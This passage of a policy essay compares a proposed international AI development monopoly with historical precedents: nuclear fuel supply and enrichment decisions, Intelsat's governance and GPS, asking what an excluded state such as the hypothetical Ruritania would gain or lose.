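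*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and defends it. Hatz accepts most of the differences, but argues that a precedent we shouldn't copy can still supply concepts, show that radical proposals once had serious support, and warn of what won't work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. Nothing similar yet unites the United States and China on who should build AI. Hatz's use of history seems sound, and it makes the NPT at least as much a warning as an encouragement for advocates of a monopoly.

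Hatz also co-wrote a two-part series on Atoms for Peace for the blog The Next Frontier, which looks for a version of Eisenhower's bargain that could work for AI. The series identifies three obstacles: AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material and its safety is hard to verify; competition makes it hard for leading developers to make credible commitments; and chip restrictions could deepen international divisions or even provoke an arms race. A monopoly that every major power joined would remove much of the competition, but there would still be no clear line between safe and dangerous AI. If some powers refused to join, the monopoly would make the divisions worse.

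The series suggests "if-then commitments" as one alternative. Developers could continue their work unless tests showed that a system had reached a dangerous capability agreed in advance, and restrictions would then apply. The tests are not yet reliable enough for this, but the approach is closer to Article IV than a monopoly is, because it restricts specific dangerous capabilities and preserves the general right to build. Ruritania's university could try its new training method and would have to stop only if the resulting system reached one of those capabilities.

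## Nuclear fuel supply and the states that chose to enrich

Under the broad reading of Article IV, NPT members may enrich uranium, but they do not need to while they can buy reactor fuel. The fuel trade is therefore the most direct test of whether a promised supply stops states from building their own enrichment plants. If it does, states should have built these plants mainly where supply had failed. Some did, but several governments had decided to enrich before any failure, for reasons that a better promise might not have changed.

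Most reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapon material usually contains 90 per cent or more (Yudin, 2010, *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*). Because the same machines can produce both, suppliers had a security reason as well as a commercial one to keep their customers buying fuel rather than enriching uranium themselves.

### The American monopoly and the halt of 1974

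In the early 1970s only the United States sold enrichment abroad on a large scale, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. France and Britain could barely cover their own needs. The Soviet Union, however, had begun offering western Europe and Japan slightly lower prices. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the three American plants, and its policy was to assure foreign buyers a fuel supply for the whole life of a reactor, on the same terms as American utilities.

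The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was running out of enrichment capacity. In 1973 it began to require customers to sign contracts at least eight years before their first delivery. Customers who would need fuel by mid-1982 had until June 1974 to sign. By then the AEC had signed contracts for reactors with a combined output of 273,000 megawatts, and requests for another 91,000 were waiting. Its plants could supply fuel for at most about 320,000 megawatts, and it stopped signing contracts that month.

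In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave firm contracts to all 15 waiting American reactors and to 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators let American reactors reuse plutonium from spent fuel, freeing some enriched uranium for export. President Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers regardless, two days before he announced his resignation. The AEC then stopped accepting new long-term orders.

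GAO's figures point to a real shortage. The government had been waiting for private companies to build the next plant, at a cost of about $3 billion, but none had committed to doing so. A supplier that means its customers no harm can still fail them by investing too little, and an AI consortium could do the same if demand for its computing power grew faster than its data centres.

The AEC had always served customers in order of arrival, but scarcity also led officials to weigh diplomatic concerns. Under the old rule, western Europe would have received one firm contract out of the 33 it wanted, and Japan 25 out of 27, so officials moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain. Egypt, Israel and Iran got provisional contracts while everyone else was waiting, because Nixon had promised them. Mexico got two firm contracts that it would otherwise have missed, because the United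 States had already made a commitment through the IAEA. When supplies were short, both a commitment made through an international body and a presidential visit could help a country get contracts.

### What else drove Urenco, Eurodif and Brazil

Two European enrichment companies, Urenco and Eurodif, took much of the market that the United States lost, but the halt can't have caused their creation because both projects began before it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty behind Urenco in March 1970, and it took effect the following year, according to the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971). France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1973.

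European utilities were slow to order American enrichment partly because Europe was planning its own. In March 1974 the AEC's Brussels office reported that they had little interest in American contracts, and GAO gives their hope of buying from Urenco and Eurodif as a main reason. They rushed to order only in June. By then Urenco was running late, and France had expanded its reactor programme after the oil crisis beyond what its share of Eurodif could fuel.

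Urenco was also commercially attractive. It used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotopes. According to a company text in the Laka Foundation's archive, centrifuge plants could be fairly small and quick to build, and could run on little electricity. The older American method, gaseous diffusion, needed enormous plants.

The halt gave the Europeans customers. According to a White House memo in the Ford Library, the United States was already losing orders to Russia, France and Germany, and with them a dominance it wanted to keep for national security. The United States took no new orders for about five years. Customers were still leaving when it started again, according to a document published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Two operating power plants were expected to end their contracts although they still needed fuel, and Urenco was expected to supply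 a new German reactor, Philippsburg-2.

More suppliers also meant more places to steal technology from. Agents of Pakistan and Iraq took Urenco's technology in the 1970s and 1980s for secret weapons programmes, as Carnegie Endowment (2013) recounts, and Pakistani suppliers later sold centrifuge designs to Iran. A defender of monopoly could fairly say that Europe's fuel independence made nuclear weapons easier to get for countries it never meant to help.

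Brazil is the usual example of a customer that turned to another supplier because of the halt. It ordered its first power reactor, Angra I, from the American company Westinghouse in 1971. According to the Wilson Center, the AEC's retreat in 1974 convinced Brazilian officials that the United States was unreliable and perhaps deliberately holding them back. A year later, Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant.

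Brazil had wanted to enrich uranium long before any foreign supplier let it down. It bought German centrifuges in the 1950s, but the United States had them seized before delivery. By 1971 its ambassador in Bonn was recommending a partnership with France or Germany, because countries that enriched would join "an oligopoly with obvious political implications". The American embassy's 1975 cable, *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, lists Brazil's aims as secure electricity, an export industry, a high-technology base and the option of a nuclear explosive. The embassy found it hard to tell how far Brazilians who already favoured the German deal had exaggerated American unreliability. It had an interest in playing down American faults, but the dates of the centrifuge purchase and the ambassador's advice support its doubts.

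The United States then made the outcome worse by persuading West Germany to withhold centrifuges and offer Brazil the jet nozzle instead, an unproven method that used a lot of energy. The programme with West Germany stalled, and in 1978 Brazil started a second one without international inspection. So the broken supply promise probably sped up a decision Brazil was inclined to make anyway, while the refusal to share technology did more to push the work into secrecy.

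### The 1978 Act and the Tarapur dispute

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978, tightened the terms for the United States' remaining customers. Earlier agreements had generally required inspection only of what the United States supplied. After a grace period of up to two years, a state without nuclear weapons could get American fuel only if it put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. The Act also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements, partly to give the United States more control over reprocessing. Fuel exports to the European Community stopped for about three months in 1978, until its members agreed to discuss the new terms.

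Neff and Jacoby (1979), in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, pointed out that the United States wanted customers to feel sure of their fuel so that they would not build enrichment plants, but each new condition made them less sure. Neff and Jacoby distinguished short-term from longer-term security. In the short term, most countries with large programmes could run their reactors for several years after losing their enrichment supplier, because fuel takes a long time to make and utilities hold big stocks. Over the next decade or two, security depends on whether a country can get contracts on acceptable terms, trust the seller to honour them and spread its purchases among several sellers. The halt and the Act caused no power cuts, but they damaged this longer-term security.

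The Act came too late to explain Urenco, Eurodif or Brazil's German deal. Argentina is a better case. It began a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978 and revealed it in 1983, when its officials blamed the American refusal to supply fuel for research reactors. Argentina's rivalry with Brazil was also a consideration.

India had a stronger legal claim than either. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised thirty years of fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and India promised to use no other enriched uranium there. India thus had guaranteed access to fuel from a single supplier. India kept Tarapur under safeguards, but in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor, and it refused to open its other plants to inspectors.

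In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two fuel shipments to India's Tarapur plant. President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipments, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them. Two years later President Reagan and Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply Tarapur instead. France did so until the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, and China and Russia later supplied fuel.

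Both governments had a case. India had kept the safeguards it accepted at Tarapur, and the United States changed its terms partway through the contract. The Americans could answer that India's nuclear test had destroyed the trust the contract depended on. India also had leverage, because the spent fuel stored at Tarapur contained plutonium and India claimed it could reprocess that fuel if the United States broke the contract. Carter's officials cited this as a reason to keep supplying fuel.

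The dispute didn't lead India to enrich uranium commercially. Most of its reactors burn natural uranium, and the small centrifuge plant it later built mainly served a submarine programme. India kept Tarapur running because France could take over the fuel contract. If the United States had still been the only supplier, India would have had to adapt Tarapur's reactors to another fuel, enrich uranium itself or shut them down.

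### Iran's share in Eurodif

Iran tried to make its supply more secure by buying part of the supplier. In 1974 the Shah's government agreed to lend France $1 billion for Eurodif's plant at Tricastin. It then took an indirect 10 per cent stake in the company, which entitled it to a tenth of the output. It was also negotiating with the planners of a private American plant. According to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, foreign shareholders there would not have seen the secret technology.

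After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new leaders cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear contracts and stopped paying Eurodif. They later changed their minds and asked for the uranium, but France refused. The two governments argued over the loan until 1991, when France agreed to repay it with interest. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium.

Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that a country can own part of a foreign plant and still get nothing from it. They tend to leave out that Iran broke the contract first and had no finished power reactor in which to use the fuel. Still, owning shares did not get Iran the uranium, and Ruritania should remember this if it is offered equity in an AI consortium as security for access.

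Iran's later enrichment is hard to explain by a lack of reactor fuel. Iran got centrifuge designs from the Pakistani network and built a plant at Natanz in secret, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. Its only power reactor, at Bushehr, started in 2011 and runs on Russian fuel. Iran has a better argument about its small research reactor in Tehran, which makes medical isotopes. In 2009 that reactor's fuel was running low, and the United States, France and Russia offered to replace it if Iran first sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. Iran wanted a simultaneous exchange on its own soil. The talks failed, and in 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent itself.

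A 2015 agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. No power reactor needs uranium enriched to that level, and it would need little further enrichment to become weapons-grade.

### The consortium offers and the strikes of 2025 and 2026

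In 2025 negotiators tried to give Iran a share in enrichment without a plant of its own. The Russian state agency report *В Иране считают, что консорциума по обогащению урана с США не будет* (РИА Новости, 2025) describes an Omani proposal for a regional consortium supervised by the United States and the IAEA. The Americans wanted its plants outside Iran. An Iranian member of parliament described a version on an island under American control, with Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar as partners. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that a consortium could not replace enrichment on Iranian soil. Yudin's list of proposals from the 2000s already includes a consortium put forward by the Gulf states.

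Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and by November an Iranian foreign ministry source said the consortium was off the agenda. The proposal returned in February 2026. According to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, Iran was preparing to offer to pause enrichment for three to five years, then join a regional consortium and enrich only to 1.5 per cent. The American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle its three main sites under a permanent agreement. Mail.ru's *Сделка под авианосцами* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Iran was also willing to consider sending its highly enriched uranium to Russia.

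The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes the memorandum as requiring Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions. The head of the IAEA expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Araghchi says fighting resumed fifteen days after the June agreement.

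The American position on permanence has changed several times. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, traces it from a "red line" against any Iranian enrichment in April to President Trump's openness in May to a twenty-year suspension. In November a Saudi channel, citing unnamed sources, reported that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67 per cent on Iranian territory, but this report warrants caution. Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry denying that any nuclear details were being discussed, and Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reported that the talks were stuck a week later over an American demand for written guarantees against future enrichment.

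By early December there was no agreement. Trump said he was no longer seeking a deal, while the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested allowing limited enrichment in return for free passage through the Strait of Hormuz (both reported in Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*). Iran still has about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and Araghchi now refuses to let it leave the country, according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*.

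Whatever Iran's motives, the nuclear talks have repeatedly stalled over where the enrichment plant would be and how long Iran would have to go without one. A permanent AI monopoly would settle both points against the excluded state from the start. But having its own enrichment plants hasn't made Iran secure. They led to sanctions and two rounds of bombing, and Iran still has only one working power reactor. The UAE gave up enrichment and by 2024 had four working reactors, which can supply about a quarter of its electricity.

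### Fuel held in reserve

Several stockpiles now exist for countries that lose their supplier. The United States keeps about 230 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which foreign buyers may request if their supply is disrupted. The IAEA is involved in two others. One is a Russian reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, enough for about two full loads of a large reactor. An IAEA member that has no nuclear weapons and is under full safeguards may request some if its supplier has cut it off for political reasons. The IAEA decides whether the request qualifies, and Russia has promised to grant the export licences. Russia also runs an enrichment centre at Angarsk in which other countries can buy shares, though Yudin notes that shareholders get no access to the technology.

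The other belongs to the IAEA and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. The IAEA finished filling it in December 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, made the first pledge in 2006. Donors gave $150 million, enough to cover twenty years of operation according to NucNet, or ten according to NS Energy.

A state can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot replace the fuel from the market, another government or anywhere else. The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and be complying with it. The agency's director general can approve a request without a board vote, which makes it harder for a hostile government to block a sale. The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to refill the bank.

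The bank holds roughly one full load for one large reactor. Since a reactor replaces between a fifth and a third of its fuel each year, that would last three to five years. This would help a country with one or two reactors a lot, but a country with twenty very little. The uranium also arrives as a chemical compound that a factory has to make into fuel assemblies, and assemblies made for one reactor generally don't fit another. If the only company that makes the right assemblies is in the country that imposed the cut-off, the bank won't solve the problem.

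The conditions also exclude the disputes in which the bank might seem most useful. India could not have drawn on the bank for Tarapur in 1980 because it refused comprehensive safeguards, and Iran's record would have disqualified it for most of the past twenty years. The bank would protect a state that obeys the rules but loses its supply for an unrelated reason. An AI reserve would be open to the same criticism if the consortium that cut off a state also judged whether that state's conduct qualified it to use the reserve.

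Nobody has ever requested uranium from the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, the plant's operator told The Astana Times (*IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). This may be because the bank discourages suppliers from cutting customers off, but a simpler explanation is that eligible states have so far been able to buy fuel elsewhere.

### Why developing states resisted

Neither the Angarsk reserve nor the IAEA bank requires a state to give up enrichment. Earlier proposals did, and they caused lasting suspicion. In 2004 President George W. Bush suggested that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that didn't already have a full-scale working plant, and guarantee fuel at a reasonable price to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Argentina announced in 2006 that it would revive its Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant, which would help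 it count among the states that already had plants if such a rule were adopted.

Yudin collected the objections of states that buy fuel. They feared that the schemes would weaken their rights under Article IV and deny them advanced technology in the name of non-proliferation. They also suspected the suppliers of forming a cartel, and doubted that the promised fuel would arrive. Nearly all the proposals had come from countries that sold fuel or hoped to. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) reports that some non-weapon states thought that a market based in the nuclear-weapon states and a few close allies distorted what the treaty had promised.

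These objections led developing countries on the IAEA's board to stop its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, from moving ahead with two fuel bank proposals in June 2009. The board approved the Angarsk reserve that November by 23 votes to 8, and the IAEA's own bank in December 2010 with no votes against and several abstentions. By then the bank's backers were stressing that every state would keep the right to build its own plants, and that they only hoped the bank would, as NTI later put it, give states the confidence not to.

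Many of the objectors had no reactors and no prospect of an enrichment plant for decades, but they had reasons to keep the right to enrich. Keeping it required nothing of them, and it might become more valuable if their economies grew. They would also have given it up in return for a promise from countries whose promises they doubted. Yudin found broad agreement by 2010 that a fuel scheme should attract states without requiring them to renounce anything. ElBaradei's longer-term plan would also have put every existing enrichment plant, including those of the great powers, under multilateral control, but no supplier has done this with its whole industry.

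### Why most buyers do not enrich

Despite these disputes, most countries with reactors buy their fuel. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and roughly a dozen of them enrich uranium, several on a small scale or for military use. Spain, Sweden, Finland, the Czech Republic and Mexico have run reactors for decades on uranium that others enriched. This is good evidence that access can be enough for a state that mainly wants electricity.

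Competition is part of the reason. Four companies now do nearly all commercial enrichment: Russia's Rosatom, Urenco, France's Orano and China's CNNC. A buyer can protect itself by signing with two or three of them, as Neff and Jacoby recommended, and each seller knows that it will lose business if it proves unreliable, as the United States did after 1974. Ukraine once depended on Russia for its reactor fuel, but it had another supplier, Westinghouse, when it stopped buying from Russia in 2022. Only about six of its fifteen reactors used Westinghouse fuel at the time, and Westinghouse has since begun to supply others. The change has taken years of testing.

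Some reasons not to enrich would apply even without competition among suppliers. An enrichment plant is expensive, and a country with two reactors would pay far more to fuel them itself than to buy from a plant that serves fifty. Some buyers rely on an ally for their defence and don't want to alarm it. South Korea, which has more than twenty reactors, long went without enrichment largely because its agreement with the United States restricted the practice. It never lost interest, and in November 2025 the Trump administration agreed to support a process that would lead to South Korean enrichment.

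The monopoly years help to distinguish between these explanations. While the United States was the only large seller, with a good record and reasonable prices, most small customers did not try to enrich uranium themselves. The customers that did were rich industrial countries with big reactor programmes and capable engineers, and they began before the supply failed. If AI followed the same pattern, Ruritania might be content to rely on a consortium for years while countries such as France, Japan and South Korea looked for ways to stop depending on it.

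Small buyers benefited from that search without taking part in it. A country that never considered building a centrifuge got a second and a third supplier because Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and France had been free to build theirs. The security of its fuel supply therefore depended more on other countries' right to build than on its own. A permanent AI monopoly would remove that protection even if the ban did not affect Ruritania's own plans.

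The United States has since come to depend on foreign suppliers itself. Its old plants closed, and by 2023 its utilities were buying about a quarter of their enrichment from Russia. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with exceptions until 2028. That December, ExchangeMonitor's *Six companies added to long-term DOE deal to supply domestic uranium* (2024) reported on a government contract worth $3.4 billion over ten years to buy enriched uranium from domestic suppliers. One of the companies chosen was running only sixteen centrifuges. Rebuilding will be slow and expensive, but no treaty forbids it, and American utilities can buy from Urenco and Orano in the meantime.

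## Intelsat and satellite navigation

Only about thirty countries need reactor fuel, but nearly every country makes international calls and uses satellite navigation. For years, each service had a single provider for almost the whole world. Intelsat, an international organisation owned by its users, carried calls and television between continents from 1965. The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose signal anyone may use. Other states remained free to build their own communications and navigation satellites, and some built each kind.

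### The interim agreement of 1964

The United States could have built a communications satellite system alone, but Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it looked for partners. President Kennedy wanted a quick success after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and his government hoped to win over developing countries by bringing them satellite links. It expected the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system serving mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) to work with other nations. Western European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised that their technology was too far behind. They bargained as a bloc instead, and in August 1964 they signed an interim agreement with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia.

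Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), Intelsat's members shared an estimated cost of $200 million and owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid. COMSAT managed the system. Members' companies would get a matching share of the manufacturing work if their bids were as good as anyone else's. The agreement left out rocket technology. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system, so a member could learn a lot about satellites without gaining permission to use those inventions in a competing system.

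Each member's share of the votes in Intelsat depended on its expected use of the system, and forecasts of telephone traffic gave the United States about 60 per cent. Later members could have no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, which was enough to win an ordinary vote alone. On fourteen important matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, the United States also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After sixty days of deadlock, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, so the United States could make them without Europe.

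Europe accepted this partly because the arrangement was temporary. The members had to hold a conference on permanent terms, which they hoped would take effect by January 1970. But the interim agreement would stay in force until something replaced it. American negotiators wanted to prolong it as long as they could, and the replacement took effect three years late, in February 1973.

The United States eventually accepted a smaller role, even though it could have held out, probably partly because it needed the other countries. A call from New York to Lagos required a ground station in Nigeria, and each country had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. An AI consortium could train its models without Ruritania's help, so Ruritania would have less to bargain with when its own interim treaty came up for renewal.

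### Shares and votes after 1971

Intelsat's permanent terms are in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), which states began signing in August 1971. Each member's share of the investment had to match its share of total use, so a country whose traffic grew would invest more, earn more of the return and gain more votes. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s. Under Forethought's AI plan, by contrast, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity however much other countries used the models.

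No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on Intelsat's board. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however many votes they held. With 40 per cent, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three other governors to vote with it to block a decision under the second rule.

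Small members could also take part with a minimum share of 0.05 per cent, which would cost $250,000 if the total capital were $500 million. Five or more small members from the same region could share a seat on the board, however little they had invested, but there could be only five such seats. Every state also had one vote in an assembly that dealt with general policy. Legal disputes between a member and the organisation went to arbitration. The assembly could expel a state for breaking the rules, but only by a two-thirds vote and after considering the state's defence.

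Countries could use Intelsat without joining it. The board set terms for outsiders, and the agreement required it to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use. A poor country outside Intelsat would therefore pay the same for a circuit as the United States. Rein and Frank, in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, count 114 member nations and note that Intelsat served other countries as well. For Ruritania, an equal-rate clause would be clearly better than just being able to buy API access.

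### The rule against economic harm

The 1971 agreement still aimed for a single global system, and Article XIV gave Intelsat some protection from competitors. A member that wanted satellites for calls within its own territory had to consult the board, but only about whether they would interfere with Intelsat's frequencies and orbital positions. A member planning a separate international system also had to consult the assembly to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The assembly had six months to respond, and its findings were only recommendations. The agreement exempted satellites built solely for national security.

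Intelsat never barred a state from building satellites for domestic use, and its protection against international rivals was fairly weak. Lawyers disagreed about whether a member could go ahead with a rival system after an unfavourable finding, but Intelsat had no power to seize a satellite or stop a launch. No article of the interim agreement forbids members to build a separate system, though its preamble speaks of a single global one and Forethought describes regional systems as disallowed under it.

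The stronger restraint was American control of rockets. The White House's *Policy Concerning U.S. Assistance in the Development of Foreign Communications Satellite Capabilities* (1967) allowed officials to refuse satellites, components, detailed drawings and launches to any country that would use them against the single global system. It did not restrict the ground stations that countries needed to use satellites. The White House's *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966) had already told agencies to encourage less-developed nations to build these stations.

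France and West Germany soon ran into this policy. They had built an experimental communications satellite, Symphonie, but had no rocket that could launch it. The United States launched it in 1974 on condition that it not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments have often cited that condition as a reason for developing the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979. France had wanted an independent launcher since the early 1960s, so the condition probably strengthened an existing ambition, and it didn't persuade France to keep relying on American launches.

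### What poorer states received

Before satellites, a call between two African capitals often went through London or Paris, along cables laid for colonial traffic. Intelsat let any country with a ground station connect directly to any other. It used geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. AT&T had been working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need more expensive ground stations to follow them. The American military also preferred geostationary satellites, so poorer countries benefited from a decision the United States had made partly for its own reasons.

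The 1971 agreement also let countries use Intelsat's satellites for domestic calls. Algeria began leasing capacity in 1975 to reach towns in the Sahara without buying a satellite. Intelsat's help to the public was limited, though. A country had to pay for its own ground station, which cost several million dollars, and the equal rate applied to its telephone company, which was usually a monopoly and could charge callers much more.

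Equal rates became most valuable to poorer countries once Intelsat had competitors. When competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, its rule against discrimination required it to charge the lower prices everywhere. According to Forethought, prices in developing countries would otherwise have been much higher. As in the fuel trade, countries that would never build their own systems benefited because other countries were free to build theirs.

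### How the monopoly ended

Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the United States followed in 1974. Indonesia, which has thousands of islands and at the time had few telephone lines between them, started its own satellite service in 1976, within five years of signing the Intelsat agreement. It could not build satellites but was free to own them, so it bought them from an American manufacturer and paid the United States to launch them.

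Regional systems came next. European telephone administrations founded Eutelsat in 1977 and launched its first satellite in 1983, and the Arab states had their own satellites two years later. Intelsat's assembly generally found that such systems would do no significant economic harm.

Private American companies applied in 1983 to compete with Intelsat across the Atlantic, and President Reagan allowed it the following year. At first, competitors could not connect their circuits to the public telephone network, which supplied most of Intelsat's income. According to a regulatory text in the space-law collection of JAXA, Japan's space agency, this restriction was meant to prevent significant economic harm, though no such regime could be "air-tight". In 1988 the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened, and during the 1990s Intelsat lost most of its ordinary telephone traffic to cables.

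By then its richest members had little reason to preserve it. They could buy from other companies, and with the Cold War over, the United States no longer needed satellites to win friends in developing countries. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's American business unless it became a private company, and the members privatised it in 2001. Poor countries each had a vote in the assembly, but they could not use it to make the United States keep supporting an organisation it no longer wanted.

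The members tried to protect the customers who depended on Intelsat most. Until 2013, contracts limited what the company could charge many poorer countries, and a small treaty body called ITSO remained to oversee the company's public duties. The member states also kept a common claim to certain orbital positions and their frequencies. The company went through bankruptcy and in 2025 became part of its rival SES. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) says several of the common positions have since disappeared. In the latest case, the government that held the registration asked to cancel it four days before stronger protection took effect.

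### Forethought's case for the model

Forethought likes Intelsat because it gave the United States most of the control and still offered its allies something worth having. Intelsat was also quick. The United States committed to a global system in 1961 and signed the interim agreement in 1964, and the system had worldwide coverage in 1969, in time for the moon landing. Forethought adds that an international project can influence what kind of technology gets built, as happened with the choice of geostationary satellites. It claims only that Intelsat is a promising design if governments decide to centralise AGI development, and does not claim to have shown that centralising is a good idea.

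Forethought also lists four ways the comparison is imperfect. AGI could bring much larger benefits than satellites and would matter more to the military. Governments have so far been less involved in developing it, and the United States depends more on its allies, especially for chips. Forethought thinks the comparison still holds and that some of these differences may help. For example, larger benefits could make allies more willing to accept a small share.

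The most serious difference for Ruritania, which the list omits, is that Intelsat's members kept the right to build their own systems, whereas the AI plan depends on taking that right away. This makes it hard to treat Intelsat's good record as evidence for a development monopoly. Europe got better terms in 1971, when it was already developing its own satellites, and Intelsat cut its prices when customers had alternatives. Intelsat's history gives no reason to think the United States would have been as generous to partners who had promised never to compete, though it might have been.

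Satellite links, like reactor fuel, were easier to share safely than AI is, because a telephone circuit can't help its users build another satellite.

### GPS and its free signal

GPS satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver compares signals from at least four of them to work out its position and correct its own clock. The receiver sends nothing back, so one more user costs the American government nothing and the government doesn't know who is using the signal.

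GPS satellites send an open signal for civilians and encrypted ones for the armed forces of the United States and its allies. In 1983 Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan then announced that civil aircraft everywhere would be able to use GPS once it was ready. In 1994 the United States told the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, that it would provide the open signal without direct charge for the foreseeable future and give six years' notice before ending it. Congress later put free worldwide service into American law. But foreign users have no shares in GPS and no vote on how the United States runs it.

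For most of the 1990s, the United States deliberately made the open signal less accurate. Under a policy called selective availability, the satellites added small, changing errors to their timing, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors. During the Gulf War, the army was short of military receivers and its soldiers were using civilian ones, so the United States temporarily switched the errors off. Civilians also corrected the errors themselves, using fixed stations at precisely known positions to measure the error and broadcast a correction to ships or surveyors nearby.

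President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, and accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. He had promised in 1996, before the European Union proposed a competing system, to end it within ten years. Competition therefore can't have been the original reason, although it may have hastened the change. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next satellites without the feature.

In a war, the United States can still deny the open GPS signal by jamming civilian frequencies around the fighting while its forces keep using their own encrypted signals. When the Clinton administration ended selective availability, it announced that it had demonstrated this ability. But jamming affects every civilian receiver in range, including those of Americans and their allies, so it cannot cut off a ministry without also cutting off the hospital next door. An AI consortium selling API access could cut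 off only the ministry, because it would know which customer sent each request.

### Why Europe, China and India built their own

The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999. It argued that Europe's transport should not depend on a foreign military system whose owner accepted no liability if it failed, and that European companies should have a share of a growing market. President Jacques Chirac of France warned in 2001 that without Galileo, Europe would become technologically subordinate to the United States. The American government objected strongly, partly because Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a new GPS military signal. If an enemy used Galileo, American forces might not be able to jam it without also jamming their own signal. A 2004 agreement settled the dispute by changing the signals, and Europe went ahead with Galileo.

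The European Commission expected private investors to pay much of the cost of Galileo, but negotiations with them collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, about eight years late, and had cost roughly €10 billion by then. Europeans relied on GPS throughout the delay, and the United States did not cut them off.

China built BeiDou in stages, starting with two experimental satellites in 2000 and reaching global coverage in 2020. Press reports put the cost at around $10 billion. In a 2016 white paper, the Chinese government gave national security and economic development as its reasons for building the system. China had also tried the cheaper option of joining Europe's Galileo project. It agreed in 2003 to contribute €200 million, but the Europeans denied it access to the encrypted government service, and it returned to its own system.

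Two stories give a more dramatic explanation of why China built BeiDou. In 1993 the United States suspected a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors eventually found none. According to some Chinese accounts, the Americans cut off the ship's GPS and left it drifting, but the satellites could not have denied the signal to one ship, and nobody has published evidence that the US Navy jammed it. In the other story, also unconfirmed, a retired Chinese officer said that the army lost track of missiles during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 because of interference with GPS. That crisis can't have been where BeiDou started, because a Chinese engineer had proposed a national system in 1983 and the government had approved one in 1994.

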